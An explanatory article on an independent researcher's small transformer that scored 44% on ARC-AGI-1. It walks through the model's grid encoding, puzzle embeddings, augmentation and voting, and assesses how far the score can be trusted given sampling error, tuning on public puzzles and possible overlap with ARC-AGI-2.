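# The 44% score on ARC-AGI-1 by a small transformer trained from scratch

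## What was reported and what ARC-AGI-1 tests

ARC-AGI-1 is a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle has its own hidden rule, which the solver must work out from a few solved examples and apply to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, but AI systems did badly on them for about five years.

In early 2026 Mithil, an independent researcher with a degree in engineering physics from IIT Bombay, reported a score of 44% on ARC-AGI-1's 400 public evaluation puzzles. The solver was a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, but Mithil trained it from scratch on puzzles only. Training took an hour and a half on one Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, and the whole run cost 67 cents.

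The write-up, *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, comes with open code called mdlARC, so anyone with a similar card can repeat the run. The 44% is about 176 of 400 puzzles. The 67 cents is the price of renting the card for those 90 minutes, at about 45 cents an hour. It covers training and answering but not the earlier trial runs. The post also reports 7% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder 2025 successor in the same format. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmarks, put 120 puzzles in each ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set, so 7% is about eight puzzles.

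OpenAI's experimental model o3-preview had already scored 75% in December 2024, and 87% with more computing power, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* page. The 44% score drew attention because the network was so small and cheap and had learned from only about a thousand puzzles.

### From a theory to 44%

The project began, before it had a model, with Mithil's post of 11 November 2025, *Why all ARC-AGI solvers fail today (and how to fix them)* (2025), which argued that existing solvers scored low because they did not learn from some of the data available to them. According to dated notes at the top of the post, a first model had scored 12% by 5 December, and Mithil expected it to reach 30%. By 18 December it had reached 27.5% for about $2, and Mithil raised the forecast to 50% within two weeks.

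That December version, described in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, was a four-layer transformer that trained in two hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Mithil did not reach 50% in two weeks, and the next result Mithil published, in March, was still below 50%. An unfinished draft, *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in just 70 cents*, was online by 3 March 2026, with to-do notes in place of a picture and some of the explanations. The blog dates the post 5 March. By 19 April the finished post was online, with the cost lowered to 67 cents. Mithil attributes the higher score mostly to newer components, more varied and better shuffled data, and a doubling of the layers to eight.

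Most people heard of the result when the post reached the discussion site Hacker News around the start of September 2026. Mithil told readers there that the work dated from "Dec-Feb", so it should be compared with models from the winter of 2025–26. Mithil had revised the post by then, but the headline figures had not changed. Readers in September quoted passages that are not in the April text, including a proposal to make every competing model train from scratch after submission.

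### What a puzzle looks like

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* includes a small puzzle that shows the whole format. The files store each grid as rows of digits that stand for colours. Here, a slash marks the end of a row.

| | Input grid | Output grid |
|---|---|---|
| Example pair 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Example pair 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Example pair 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
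| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | hidden |

The rule is to find the one coloured cell and fill the grid with its colour, so the hidden answer is 8 8 / 8 8. A solver that only memorises fails even this easy puzzle, because colour 8 appears in none of the examples and none of them has its coloured cell in the bottom right corner. The solver has to infer from three examples a rule that works for any colour and any position.

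Real puzzles are bigger, with grids of up to 30 rows and 30 columns and ten possible values in each cell. The rules involve things like completing a symmetrical pattern or working out what lies behind an object. A puzzle has at least two example pairs, most often three, and usually a single test input. The solver must also infer the size of the output grid.

An answer is correct only if it matches the hidden grid in shape and in the colour of every cell. Some teams also track the share of cells they get right to measure their own progress, but this does not count towards the leaderboard score. The solver gets two attempts at each test input, which helps when the examples fit two readings of the rule. Random guessing has almost no chance of success, because even if the solver knows that the output is 10 by 10, there are 10<sup>100</sup> ways to fill it in.

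### The four sets of puzzles

The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles in four sets, which Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*, describe as follows.

| Set | Puzzles | Difficulty | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | easy | learning the format and the basic concepts |
| Public evaluation | 400 | hard | letting researchers test their own systems |
| Semi-private evaluation | 100 | hard | testing commercial models over the internet |
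| Private evaluation | 100 | hard | scoring the official competition |

The two public sets are on the web with their answers. ARC Prize keeps the other two hidden, but the semi-private set is less secure than the private one. To test a commercial model, the organisers have to send the semi-private puzzles to the company that runs it, which risks a leak each time. The private puzzles never leave the competition's own machines. In 2024 each entry had to solve them with one graphics card, in under 12 hours and without an internet connection.

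Mithil's 44% comes from the public evaluation set. Researchers normally measure progress on this set, but it is also where they can most easily fool themselves, because they can adjust a model after seeing its score and retest it as often as they like. ARC Prize warns against this in its guide. Chollet and colleagues count only private-set results as the state of the art.

### What Chollet wanted to measure

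Chollet built the benchmark around a criticism of deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data. A system can become very good at a task if developers train it on enough examples, but that skill is little evidence of how it would handle a different task. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the 2019 paper that introduced the puzzles, Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills on tasks it does not know. ARC Prize summarizes this definition in *ARC-AGI Series* as a question: "how quickly can you learn new skills?"

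Each puzzle therefore has a different logic, so that practice on one should not reveal how to solve the next. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world, but they do require what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, simple notions like inside and outside, and counting with small numbers. Children have these concepts by about age four. The public training puzzles are meant to expose a solver to all of them.

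People can solve nearly all of the puzzles. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the original private set, and between them they solved every puzzle. In a New York University study, 99% of the public evaluation puzzles were solved by at least one of the ten online workers who tried each one. Neural networks at first solved almost none. No deep-learning entry scored above 1% in the first competition, in 2020, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored zero on the public evaluation puzzles.

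The 2020 winner scored 20% without any learning. It searched by brute force through combinations of ready-made grid operations until one fitted the examples. Chollet and colleagues later pooled all of that year's entries, all of which used some form of brute-force search, and found that 49% of the private puzzles had been solved by at least one entry. They concluded that a large part of ARC-AGI-1 carries no useful signal about general intelligence. The 49% isn't directly comparable to Mithil's 44%, because it combines many programs and comes from a different set of puzzles. Still, it is evidence that a solver can solve a good share of these puzzles without anything one would call reasoning.

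In January 2025, after o3-preview's result, Chollet described ARC-AGI-1 as the most basic possible test of fluid intelligence, the ability to work things out in unfamiliar situations. He said a system that fails has almost none of this ability, while passing shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" but "says rather little about how intelligent your system is". Mithil's post similarly summarizes Chollet's position: fluid intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for artificial general intelligence, and solving the benchmark does not mean that anyone has built it. Whether 44% counts as passing is also debatable, because the competition's grand prize required 85%.

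Mithil wants the benchmark to test sample efficiency, or how well a system performs for the amount of data it has learned from. ARC-AGI-1 suits this purpose because it offers so little data to learn from and because, by Mithil's account, every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. This is close to Chollet's definition, which is also about efficiency. The leaderboard score alone doesn't measure sample efficiency, since a system trained on a million imitation puzzles can get the same percentage as one trained on a thousand real ones.

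### The machine-learning terms

A neural network is a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the calculation gives good answers. A transformer is a neural network that works on sequences. At each position, it computes how relevant the other positions are, gathers information from the relevant ones, and passes the result to the next layer, which repeats the process. In mdlARC, as in most language models, each position can use only what came before it, and the network is trained to predict what comes next.

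The items in the sequence are called tokens. A language model uses tens of thousands of different tokens, mostly words and pieces of words. The December version of mdlARC used 14, one for each of the ten cell values and four for the start, the end, a row break, and the divider between the input and output grids. The first example pair of the miniature puzzle becomes a start token, then 1, 0, a row break, 0, 0 and so on, through the divider and the output grid to the end token. To solve a test input, the network receives everything up to the divider and generates the rest one token at a time.

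The digits are only labels. Colour 4 is not twice colour 2, so arithmetic on the labels would be meaningless. The network therefore first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that starts out random and becomes more useful through training. In mdlARC, each puzzle also has an embedding.

The training loss measures how wrong the network's predictions are. At each step, the network gives a probability to every possible next token. If the correct token got probability *p*, the loss for that step is −ln *p*. The loss is about 0.1 when *p* = 0.9 and 2.3 when *p* = 0.1. Giving 14 tokens equal probability results in a loss of 2.6. The training procedure averages the loss over many tokens, works out which small change to each weight would lower the average, makes those changes, and repeats.

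A network can have a low loss and still score poorly, because the loss is an average over tokens and a grid counts as correct only if every cell is right. If a network gets each cell right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 100-cell grid without a mistake only 37% of the time, and a 400-cell grid less than 2% of the time.

A thousand puzzles is very little data for a transformer, so most teams that train networks on ARC, Mithil included, augment it by rotating the grids, mirroring them or swapping their colours. They apply the same change to every pair in a puzzle. In the miniature puzzle, rotating every grid by 90 degrees or swapping colours 4 and 7 gives new grids with the same rule. Sometimes the rule changes too, as when objects that fall downwards in the original fall sideways in the rotated copy. The copy is still a valid puzzle because they fall sideways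 in every pair.

Finally, test-time training lets a network keep learning after its main training ends, when developers normally freeze its weights. Every ARC puzzle comes with a few solved examples, and a solver can adjust its weights on those before it answers. Chollet and colleagues wrote at the end of 2024 that no system with frozen weights that predicted the output grid directly had scored above 11%, while the best systems with test-time training were above 50%. Most of those systems started from a pretrained language model. Mithil's mdlARC instead starts from random weights and trains on the training puzzles and the example pairs of all the evaluation puzzles in a single run, with the test outputs held back.

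## How the model represents, learns and answers a puzzle

mdlARC never processes a whole puzzle at once, but handles each example pair and each test input as a separate sequence. This design dates from the December version, and *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes the later model as largely the same approach with better components.

### From two grids to one sequence

The first example pair of the miniature puzzle becomes 13 tokens. Each token also has three coordinates: x for the column, y for the row, and z for the layer. The two grids are on different layers.

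| Place in sequence | Token | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | row break | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | divider | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | row break | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 13 | end | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The coordinates of the cells and of the start, divider and end tokens come from *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*. That post doesn't specify where the row breaks go or whether one follows the last row of a grid. In the table, each row break is one step past the end of its row, and the last row has none.

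The coordinates are there because flattening a grid into a sequence separates related cells by distances that vary with grid size. In the table, the cell directly below the top left one comes three tokens later, but in a grid 30 columns wide it comes 31 tokens later. The top left cells of the input and the output are 6 tokens apart in this pair, 110 apart if both grids are 10 by 10, and 930 apart if both are 30 by 30. If the output is wider or narrower than the input, the distance between corresponding cells also changes from row to row.

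A network that only had each token's place in the sequence would have to learn what "directly below" means separately for every grid width. With three coordinates, "directly below" is always one step in y, and the same place in the other grid is always two steps in z. Other people working on ARC had discussed using two coordinates, but Mithil thought this would force the network to learn the grid's size indirectly, presumably because two grids in a single plane have to lie side by side, so the step between matching cells depends on the first grid's size.

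### How rotation encodes position

The coordinates affect the network through attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. The network computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. The score between one token's query *q* and another token's key *k* is their dot product divided by √*d*, where *d* is the number of entries in each vector. The softmax function turns a token's scores into weights that add up to 1. The token's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

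Nothing in this calculation depends on where the tokens are. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, added position by rotating the queries and keys before taking the dot product. Two numbers in a vector can be drawn as an arrow in a plane. For a token at position *m*, the method turns the arrow (*a*, *b*) by the angle *m*θ:

(*a*, *b*) → (*a* cos *m*θ − *b* sin *m*θ, *a* sin *m*θ + *b* cos *m*θ)

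Say the query's arrow pointed at angle α before the rotation and the key's at angle β. The query is at position *m* and the key at position *n*, so the arrows now point at α + *m*θ and β + *n*θ. The dot product of two arrows depends on their lengths and the angle between them:

*q* · *k* = |*q*| |*k*| cos(α − β + (*m* − *n*)θ)

The positions appear only as the difference *m* − *n*. Two tokens three steps apart get the same score at the beginning of a sequence as at the end, if their contents are the same. Rotation also leaves a vector's length unchanged, as *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) points out, so position affects the score only through the angle.

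A real query has many such arrows, and each turns at its own speed. Su and colleagues set the *i*-th arrow to turn θ<sub>i</sub> = 10000<sup>−2(i−1)/d</sup> radians per step. The fastest arrow turns one radian per step, about 57 degrees, and the slowest turns little more than a ten-thousandth of that.

The method extends to several dimensions by dividing the arrows among them. Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, describe two- and three-dimensional versions of this kind. With three coordinates, some arrows turn according to x, some according to y and the rest according to z. The score is the sum over all of them:

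*q* · *k* = Σ<sub>x arrows</sub> *A* cos(φ + Δx θ) + Σ<sub>y arrows</sub> *A* cos(φ + Δy θ) + Σ<sub>z arrows</sub> *A* cos(φ + Δz θ)

Here Δx, Δy and Δz are the differences between the two tokens' coordinates. Each arrow has its own *A*, the product of the two lengths, and its own φ, the angle α − β before rotation. Both depend on weights that the network learns.

Training can line up matching cells by setting φ to 0 for the x and y arrows and to −2θ for the z arrows. The output cell at (1, 1, 3) and the input cell at (1, 1, 1) differ by 0, 0 and 2, so every cosine equals 1 and the score is at its maximum. For an input cell one column away, the fastest x arrow contributes cos 1 = 0.54 instead of 1, and for a cell two columns away it contributes −0.42. At six columns its contribution is back up to 0.96, because six radians is almost a full turn, but the slower arrows are not yet near a full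 turn and keep the score down. The same weights pick out the matching cell anywhere in a grid of any size.

The network predicts the next token, so at the output cell in column 0 it has to predict column 1, and the useful input cell is one column further along. That step is still fixed, so the network can learn it just as easily. The first cell of each new row is harder because the network predicts it from the row break at the far right, and the distance from there back to the left edge depends on the width of the grid.

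Su and colleagues chose their rotation speeds so that the limit on the score tends to fall with distance, because words far apart in a text are usually less related. In a flattened 30 by 30 puzzle, this would lower the limit for the cells that matter most to each other, which are 930 tokens apart but only two steps apart with three coordinates.

Mithil argues in the draft *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in just 70 cents* that this encoding is fair, because people who solve the puzzles can also see where each cell is. But Mithil does not think it is the best encoding. The formula adds an angle from content to an angle from position inside the same cosine. Mithil suspects that mixing them hurts performance, and suggests trying PoPE instead.

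### One embedding for each puzzle

The coordinates give the network the layout of a grid but not the rule. The input 0 0 / 0 8 could belong to a puzzle about filling the grid, about mirroring it, or about moving the coloured cell to the opposite corner. In mdlARC the information about which rule applies comes from the puzzle embedding. The vector that enters the first layer for each token is a plain sum:

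vector = embedding of the token + embedding of the puzzle

Training adjusts the puzzle embedding along with the other weights. Every pair in a puzzle uses the same embedding, so a change to it helps most when it improves the predictions for all the pairs. According to Mithil, the embedding therefore comes to hold what the pairs have in common, while the details of each pair stay in its grids.

When mdlARC answers a puzzle, it receives only the test input and the puzzle embedding, not the example pairs. The rule must therefore already be stored in the embedding and the weights.

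Many other solvers work differently. Cole and Osman (2025), in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, give a language model all the example pairs and the test input in one long text, so that it can compare the examples while it works on the answer. For a puzzle with three example pairs and 10 by 10 grids, this would take 774 of mdlARC's tokens before the answer starts, while mdlARC needs 111. The shorter input makes answering fast, but mdlARC has to find the puzzle's rule during training.

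The embedding for an unseen puzzle starts as random numbers, so mdlARC has to train on the puzzle's example pairs before it can answer it. ARC Prize found the same limitation in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a 27-million-parameter network from the Singapore lab Sapient. HRM receives an input grid and an identifier that selects an embedding, and ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that it works only on identifiers from its training run. HRM's developers told ARC Prize that they had compared this design with one that receives the example pairs instead. They said that supplying the pairs worked well on larger collections of puzzles, but embeddings did significantly better on ARC, where data is scarce. ARC Prize did not repeat the comparison.

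A result from the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), another small network with puzzle embeddings, suggests that a new rule usually needs changes to the rest of the network as well as a new embedding. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) compares several ways of adapting a TRM, which had scored 10% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, to unseen competition puzzles. Updating all the weights worked best, scoring 6.67%, while updating only the embeddings scored lower. This evidence is limited, because TRM is a different network and ARC-AGI-2 is harder than ARC-AGI-1.

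HRM and TRM also use many more embeddings than mdlARC. According to ARC Prize, HRM's identifier combines the puzzle with a code for how its grids have been rotated or recoloured. The model card *Tiny Recursive Model Trained on Concept ARC ARC AGI II Training* describes the same arrangement for TRM. A puzzle with a thousand altered copies therefore has a thousand embeddings, whereas in mdlARC all the copies share one. Mithil's December post says, not quite accurately, that HRM and TRM have one embedding per pair. Mithil objects that the larger number of embeddings makes memorising easier and training slower.

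### The two loss functions

The two versions of mdlARC average the loss over different parts of the sequence. Write the tokens of one pair as *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>T</sub>, and let *D* be the place of the divider. The December version averaged the loss over the whole sequence:

*L* = −1/(*T* − 1) × Σ<sub>t = 2 to T</sub> ln *p*(*s*<sub>t</sub> | *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>t−1</sub>, puzzle)

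The 44% version counts only what comes after the divider:

*L* = −1/(*T* − *D*) × Σ<sub>t = D+1 to T</sub> ln *p*(*s*<sub>t</sub> | *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>t−1</sub>, puzzle)

For the pair in the table, *T* is 13 and *D* is 7. The first formula averages 12 predictions and the second averages 6.

The six extra predictions in the December version are about the input grid. Some can only be guessed, because no rule determines which corner of the miniature grid is coloured, or in which colour. Others are predictable. For example, once a 1 has appeared in the top left corner, the remaining cells must be 0, because every input in this puzzle has exactly one coloured cell. The December loss rewarded the network for learning such regularities, and Mithil expected this to help with the outputs too, an idea that goes back to *Why all ARC-AGI solvers fail today (and how to fix them)*.

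In the 44% version, the network isn't trained to predict the input grid, but it still uses the grid because every output token can collect information from it.

The change also affects which data the model trains on. A test input has no visible output, so its sequence stops at the divider. The December version could still learn from that half-sequence, and it trained on the test inputs of the evaluation puzzles. Under the newer loss, the half-sequence contains nothing to predict. Mithil's list of changes accordingly includes building the training data from the example pairs alone. **The 44% version trains on the evaluation puzzles' example pairs but not on their test inputs**, which it first processes when it has to answer them.

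### Altered copies of each puzzle

The December version created up to 800 variants of each puzzle. A square can be rotated into four positions, and mirroring doubles that to eight. Mithil combined these eight with 100 ways of swapping the colours.

Augmentation can reveal the answer to an easy puzzle. Rotating the first example pair of the miniature puzzle by 180 degrees and replacing colour 1 with colour 8 changes the input from 1 0 / 0 0 to 0 0 / 0 8, which is the test input. The output becomes 8 8 / 8 8, which is the hidden answer, so the network could solve the puzzle from memory. Augmentation seldom reveals the whole answer to a real puzzle, but Mithil conceded in the November post that it can make many puzzles trivial. Mithil dislikes the technique and wants to remove it from mdlARC.

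Many of the miniature puzzle's copies are duplicates. Its three example pairs have 2,400 copies in total, but each input has a single coloured corner, with four possible positions and nine possible colours, so there are at most 36 different inputs. The 44% version removes such duplicates and goes through the remaining copies in shuffled order before reusing any.

All the copies share one embedding, which creates a problem that HRM and TRM do not have. Suppose objects fall downwards in the original and sideways in a rotated copy. A solver that is given the example pairs can work out the direction from them. mdlARC has only the input grid and the shared embedding, so it can't determine the direction unless something in the grid shows how it has been rotated.

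The 44% version uses a second embedding for this, with one vector for each of the eight orientations, and adds it to every token's vector along with the puzzle embedding. Mithil reports that it improved performance only very slightly. Perhaps most rules don't depend on direction, or perhaps the grids usually contain enough clues to the orientation.

Swapping colours causes the same problem. If the rule is to fill every closed shape with yellow, and yellow appears only in the outputs, then a copy that turns yellow into brown has an answer the network cannot work out from the input. The December version swapped all of colours 1 to 9. The newer version leaves colours that occur only in outputs unchanged, which keeps such puzzles solvable. This change does not help with rules that treat input colours differently, such as one that moves red objects but not blue ones.

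### Producing an answer

To answer the miniature puzzle, the network continues the sequence from the test input 0 0 / 0 8, choosing the most likely token at each step until it produces the end token. The positions of the row breaks and the end token determine the size of the output grid, so the network doesn't need a separate step to predict it. The December version used no randomness at this stage, so the same network gives the same answer every time.

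It answers each test input many times, in different versions. The method comes from Cole and Osman, who call it augment, inference, reverse-augmentation and vote. One version of the test input might be rotated by 180 degrees with colour 8 changed to colour 3, which gives 3 0 / 0 0. If the network answers 3 3 / 3 3, the program changes the 3s back to 8s and turns the grid back, and gets 8 8 / 8 8. It does this for every version and counts how often each grid comes up. With eight versions, the count might look like this:

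| Grid after reversing the changes | Votes |
|---|---|
| 8 8 / 8 8 | 4 |
| 0 0 / 0 8 | 3 |
| 0 8 / 8 8 | 1 |

The program submits the two grids with the most votes, 8 8 / 8 8 and 0 0 / 0 8, as its two attempts. The first is correct, so the test input counts as solved. It would also count if the correct grid had come second. If the correct grid had come third, the puzzle would have gone unsolved, even though the network had found the answer once.

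Voting is very good at removing small errors. A network with 99% accuracy per cell gets only 37% of its 10 by 10 grids completely right. Over 800 versions, though, about 293 answers would be the correct grid, which would win easily because the wrong answers would be spread over a huge number of different grids. There are 900 ways to get just one cell wrong, and each would receive less than one vote on average.

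That calculation assumes independent errors, but many are not independent. A network that has learned the wrong rule will produce the same wrong grid from many versions of the puzzle, and voting will then select that grid. Cole and Osman measured a 2.6-fold increase in accuracy on the private set from this method, with a language model as the solver. ARC Prize found that altered copies helped HRM more during training than as extra votes.

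In the December run, training took about 127 minutes and answering about 49, according to the project's README at the time, *27.5% on ARC-AGI in just $2 using a 28M transformer*. If the program answered all 800 versions of all 400 puzzles, it produced at least 320,000 grids in those 49 minutes, or more than a hundred per second.

### What changed after December

The December version had 28 million parameters, meaning weights of all kinds. Mithil changed most of its components for the 44% version.

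| Part | December version | 44% version |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 4 | 8 |
| Loss | both grids | output grid only |
| Feed-forward step | GELU | SwiGLU |
| Normalisation | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
| Optimiser | AdamW | NorMuon, with AdamW alongside |
| Learning rate | warm-up, then a cosine curve | warm-up, constant, then a linear decline |
| Batches | similar lengths together, padded | random, packed |
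| Colour swaps | one for the whole dataset per pass | chosen separately for each example |
| Orientation embedding | no | yes |

The extra layers allow more steps of calculation. With eight of them, the network can find an object in one layer, compare it with another object a few layers later, and use the remaining layers to produce the output.

**SwiGLU** changes the small feed-forward network that processes each token separately after attention in each layer. The old version multiplied the token's vector by a matrix, applied a smooth curve called GELU, and multiplied the result by a second matrix. SwiGLU calculates two vectors, passes one through a similar curve, and multiplies the two together number by number, so that one vector controls how much of the other gets through. There is some evidence that this matters. *Universal Reasoning Model*, a newsletter review of a related ARC network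 with the same name, ranks SwiGLU ahead of two simpler functions on ARC-AGI-1.

**RMSNorm** keeps the numbers passed between layers from growing or shrinking out of control. LayerNorm, which it replaced, subtracts the average from a vector and divides by its standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square, which takes slightly less computation.

**NorMuon** is an optimiser, the procedure that sets how far each weight moves after a batch of examples. AdamW adjusts each weight individually, based on that weight's recent history. Muon, which NorMuon builds on, treats a whole matrix of weights together and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate it. NorMuon also evens out the size of the update across neurons.

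Mithil tried plain Muon first. The model trained much faster than with AdamW, but near the end the loss hovered instead of settling. Sharply cutting the learning rate or the momentum at that point helped, but Mithil did not want to make these changes by hand. Switching to NorMuon eliminated the problem.

**The learning-rate schedule** controls the size of the steps during the run. Both the cosine schedule and the new one begin with small steps and build up to the full rate. The cosine schedule then starts to decline immediately, whereas the new one holds the full rate for a while before lowering it in a straight line. More of the run therefore happens at the full rate, and the small steps at the end let the weights settle.

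Mithil also changed the weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero unless gradients from the data counteract it. It used to apply to only some of the matrices. Now the attention weights, token embeddings and puzzle embeddings each have their own setting, so Mithil can limit how much the network stores about individual puzzles without restricting everything else.

Several changes made the data more varied. Colour swaps now differ from example to example, and each batch is a random mixture of puzzles. The December version already included ConceptARC, a related set of puzzles, and the new one can also add puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-2 overlaps with ARC-AGI-1, and Mithil warned in December against mixing the two when measuring a score on the public evaluation set. The new program has an option to filter the added puzzles.

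Mithil also used far fewer augmentations, though the post doesn't give the number. This saves computing time because every altered copy is another sequence to train on. ARC Prize's tests of HRM make it plausible that the reduction lowered the score only slightly. HRM came close to its best score with 300 copies per puzzle instead of 1,000, and with only 30 it was within 4% of that score.

**Packed sequences** save time without changing what the network learns. A graphics card processes many pairs at once, and the December version padded the shorter ones with empty tokens to equal length. A pair of 30 by 30 grids has 1,861 tokens and the miniature pair has 13, so batching them together would have added 1,848 empty tokens to the smaller pair. To limit this padding, the program grouped pairs of similar length, but then each update came from grids of similar size. The new version lays the sequences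 end to end and records where each begins. This needs no padding, so the batches can be random. Faster attention routines, one for training and one for answering, save more time.

Mithil credits the lower cost mainly to NorMuon, the faster attention and fewer augmentations. Mithil did not publish a test of each new component on its own, so it is unclear how many of the 16.5 percentage points gained since December came from, for instance, SwiGLU or the extra layers.

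## How far the 44% can be trusted as a measurement

### Sampling error

Mithil's model solved about 176 of 400 puzzles. On another 400 puzzles of the same kind and difficulty the count would have come out a little differently, because some sets happen to suit a solver better than others. The standard error measures how much. For a share *p* of *n* puzzles it is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.44 × 0.56/400) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points

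About 95% of the time, a solver's score lies within two standard errors of its true rate, which is the score it would get on an endless supply of similar puzzles. The 44% is therefore compatible with a true rate between 39% and 49%.

The difference between two systems' scores has a larger margin of error than either score alone, because both scores vary. For two systems that score around 44%, a difference is unlikely to be due to chance only if it is at least about 7 points. The improvement since December is well above that threshold, but the difference from TRM, which ARC Prize puts at about 45%, is well below it. Another project, *arc tiny transformer models*, reports 47.75% on the same 400 puzzles with a different small transformer, and 51.5% when it combines three copies of the network.

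| Compared with mdlARC's 44% | Score | Gap | 95% margin on the gap | Larger than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mdlARC, December version | 27.5% | 16.5 | ±6.5 | yes |
| TRM | about 45% | 1 | ±6.9 | no |
| *arc tiny transformer models*, one network | 47.75% | 3.75 | ±6.9 | no |
| *arc tiny transformer models*, three networks | 51.5% | 7.5 | ±6.9 | just |

These margins are cautious because they assume each system attempted a different set of puzzles. When two systems attempt the same 400, a set that is easy for one is usually easy for the other, and only the puzzles that exactly one of them solves affect the difference between their scores. The margin is then roughly 1.96 × √*d*/400, where *d* is the number of such puzzles. If *d* were 60, the margin would be 3.8 points, and the single network's lead of 3.75 points would be slightly less than the margin. Calculating the actual margin requires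 puzzle-by-puzzle results from both systems.

The 7% on ARC-AGI-2 is much less precise. Eight puzzles out of 120 give a 95% interval of about 3% to 13%, so that score can't distinguish mdlARC from TRM (8%) either.

### The 55% from several runs

The score also depends on chance in training, which starts from random weights and shuffles the data, so two runs of the same program solve slightly different sets of puzzles. Mithil writes in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that scores vary less between runs than they used to, but doesn't give the spread or say whether the 44% came from a typical run or the best one.

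In the post, Mithil counted every puzzle that at least one of several runs had solved, and got 55%, or about 220 puzzles. This gives a rough idea of how much the score varies between runs. Suppose the model solves 132 puzzles every time and another 88 half the time. Each run then solves 176 on average, and a handful of runs together solve nearly all 220. The count varies from run to run like the number of heads in 88 coin tosses, with a standard deviation of √(88 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 4.7 puzzles, or 1.2 points. If these assumptions are about right, most reruns should score within two or three points of 44%.

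The 55% is the union of five runs, which together produce up to ten answers for each test input, and it counts a puzzle as solved if any of those answers is right. The rules allow only two answers per test input, so the 55% is not a score. Nobody could submit that result without already knowing which answer to pick. Adding more runs also adds puzzles that the model got right only once, by luck.

To get a real score from several runs, you have to reduce them to two answers before looking at the solutions, for example by adding up their votes. *arc tiny transformer models* does this with its three networks, which raises its count of solved puzzles from 191 to 206. Mithil's model might gain a similar amount from pooling, but each extra run costs another 67 cents, and a correct grid that appears in only one run out of five can still lose the vote. Mithil's post presents the 55% as evidence that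 65% is within reach, not as a result. That use is reasonable, because the 55% shows that the model can produce the correct answer to many of the puzzles it misses.

### Tuning on the public puzzles

A score can be too high even if no answer enters the training data. Each time a developer keeps a change because it raised the public score, some information about those 400 puzzles gets into the design.

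Part of the effect is luck. If a developer tries 20 equally good versions and their scores scatter by the 1.2 points estimated above, the best score will on average be about 2 points above the true level. A rerun of that version would tend to score about 2 points lower.

The other part persists when the run is repeated. One of Mithil's changes was to stop swapping colours that occur only in outputs. This helps with puzzles in which such a colour matters, so the size of the gain depends on how many of the 400 public puzzles are of this kind. The gain will be smaller on a hidden set with fewer of them, and repeating the run on the public set won't change that.

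Mithil had many chances to pick lucky versions. The post lists 15 changes that affect training, and several of them contain more than one setting, such as the length of training, the number of augmentations and the separate weight decays. It doesn't mention any puzzles that Mithil set aside while making these choices. Still, picking lucky versions can explain at most a small part of the 16.5-point improvement, and most of the changes, such as SwiGLU and RMSNorm, are standard in other transformers and aren't specific to ARC.

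A simple precaution is to tune on some puzzles and report the score on others. Greenblatt (2024) did this in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, tuning a system built around a language model on the training puzzles and 100 of the public evaluation puzzles, and computing every reported result on different ones. Mithil could have tuned on 200 of the evaluation puzzles and reported the score on the other 200, though the standard error would have been 3.5 points instead of 2.5. *Navigating ARC-AGI*, a guide for newcomers, goes further and advises treating the public evaluation set as a one-shot test.

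ARC Prize also asks developers not to look at the evaluation puzzles, but Mithil looked at some. According to *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, the project's main idea came from three hours spent solving the ARC-AGI-2 test puzzles by hand. Mithil kept forming a hypothesis from the examples and then correcting it after seeing the test input, and concluded that a model should learn from test inputs too. This probably did little harm to the later measurement, because the lesson was general, it came from the newer benchmark, and the 44% version no longer trains on test inputs.

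### The overlap with ARC-AGI-2

A more specific risk is that the training data contains answers to the evaluation puzzles. ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, the official page for the newer dataset, describes its 1,000 training puzzles as a mixture of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and new ones, and the public files include the test outputs. If one of the 400 evaluation puzzles is in the ARC-AGI-2 training set, a program that loads the whole file can train on the answer it will be tested on.

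In December, Mithil warned against mixing the two datasets because of this risk. The December model used no ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so the problem doesn't affect its 27.5% score. The newer program can add those puzzles through a filter, but it is unclear from the post whether the 44% run did so, or how the filter recognises a duplicate.

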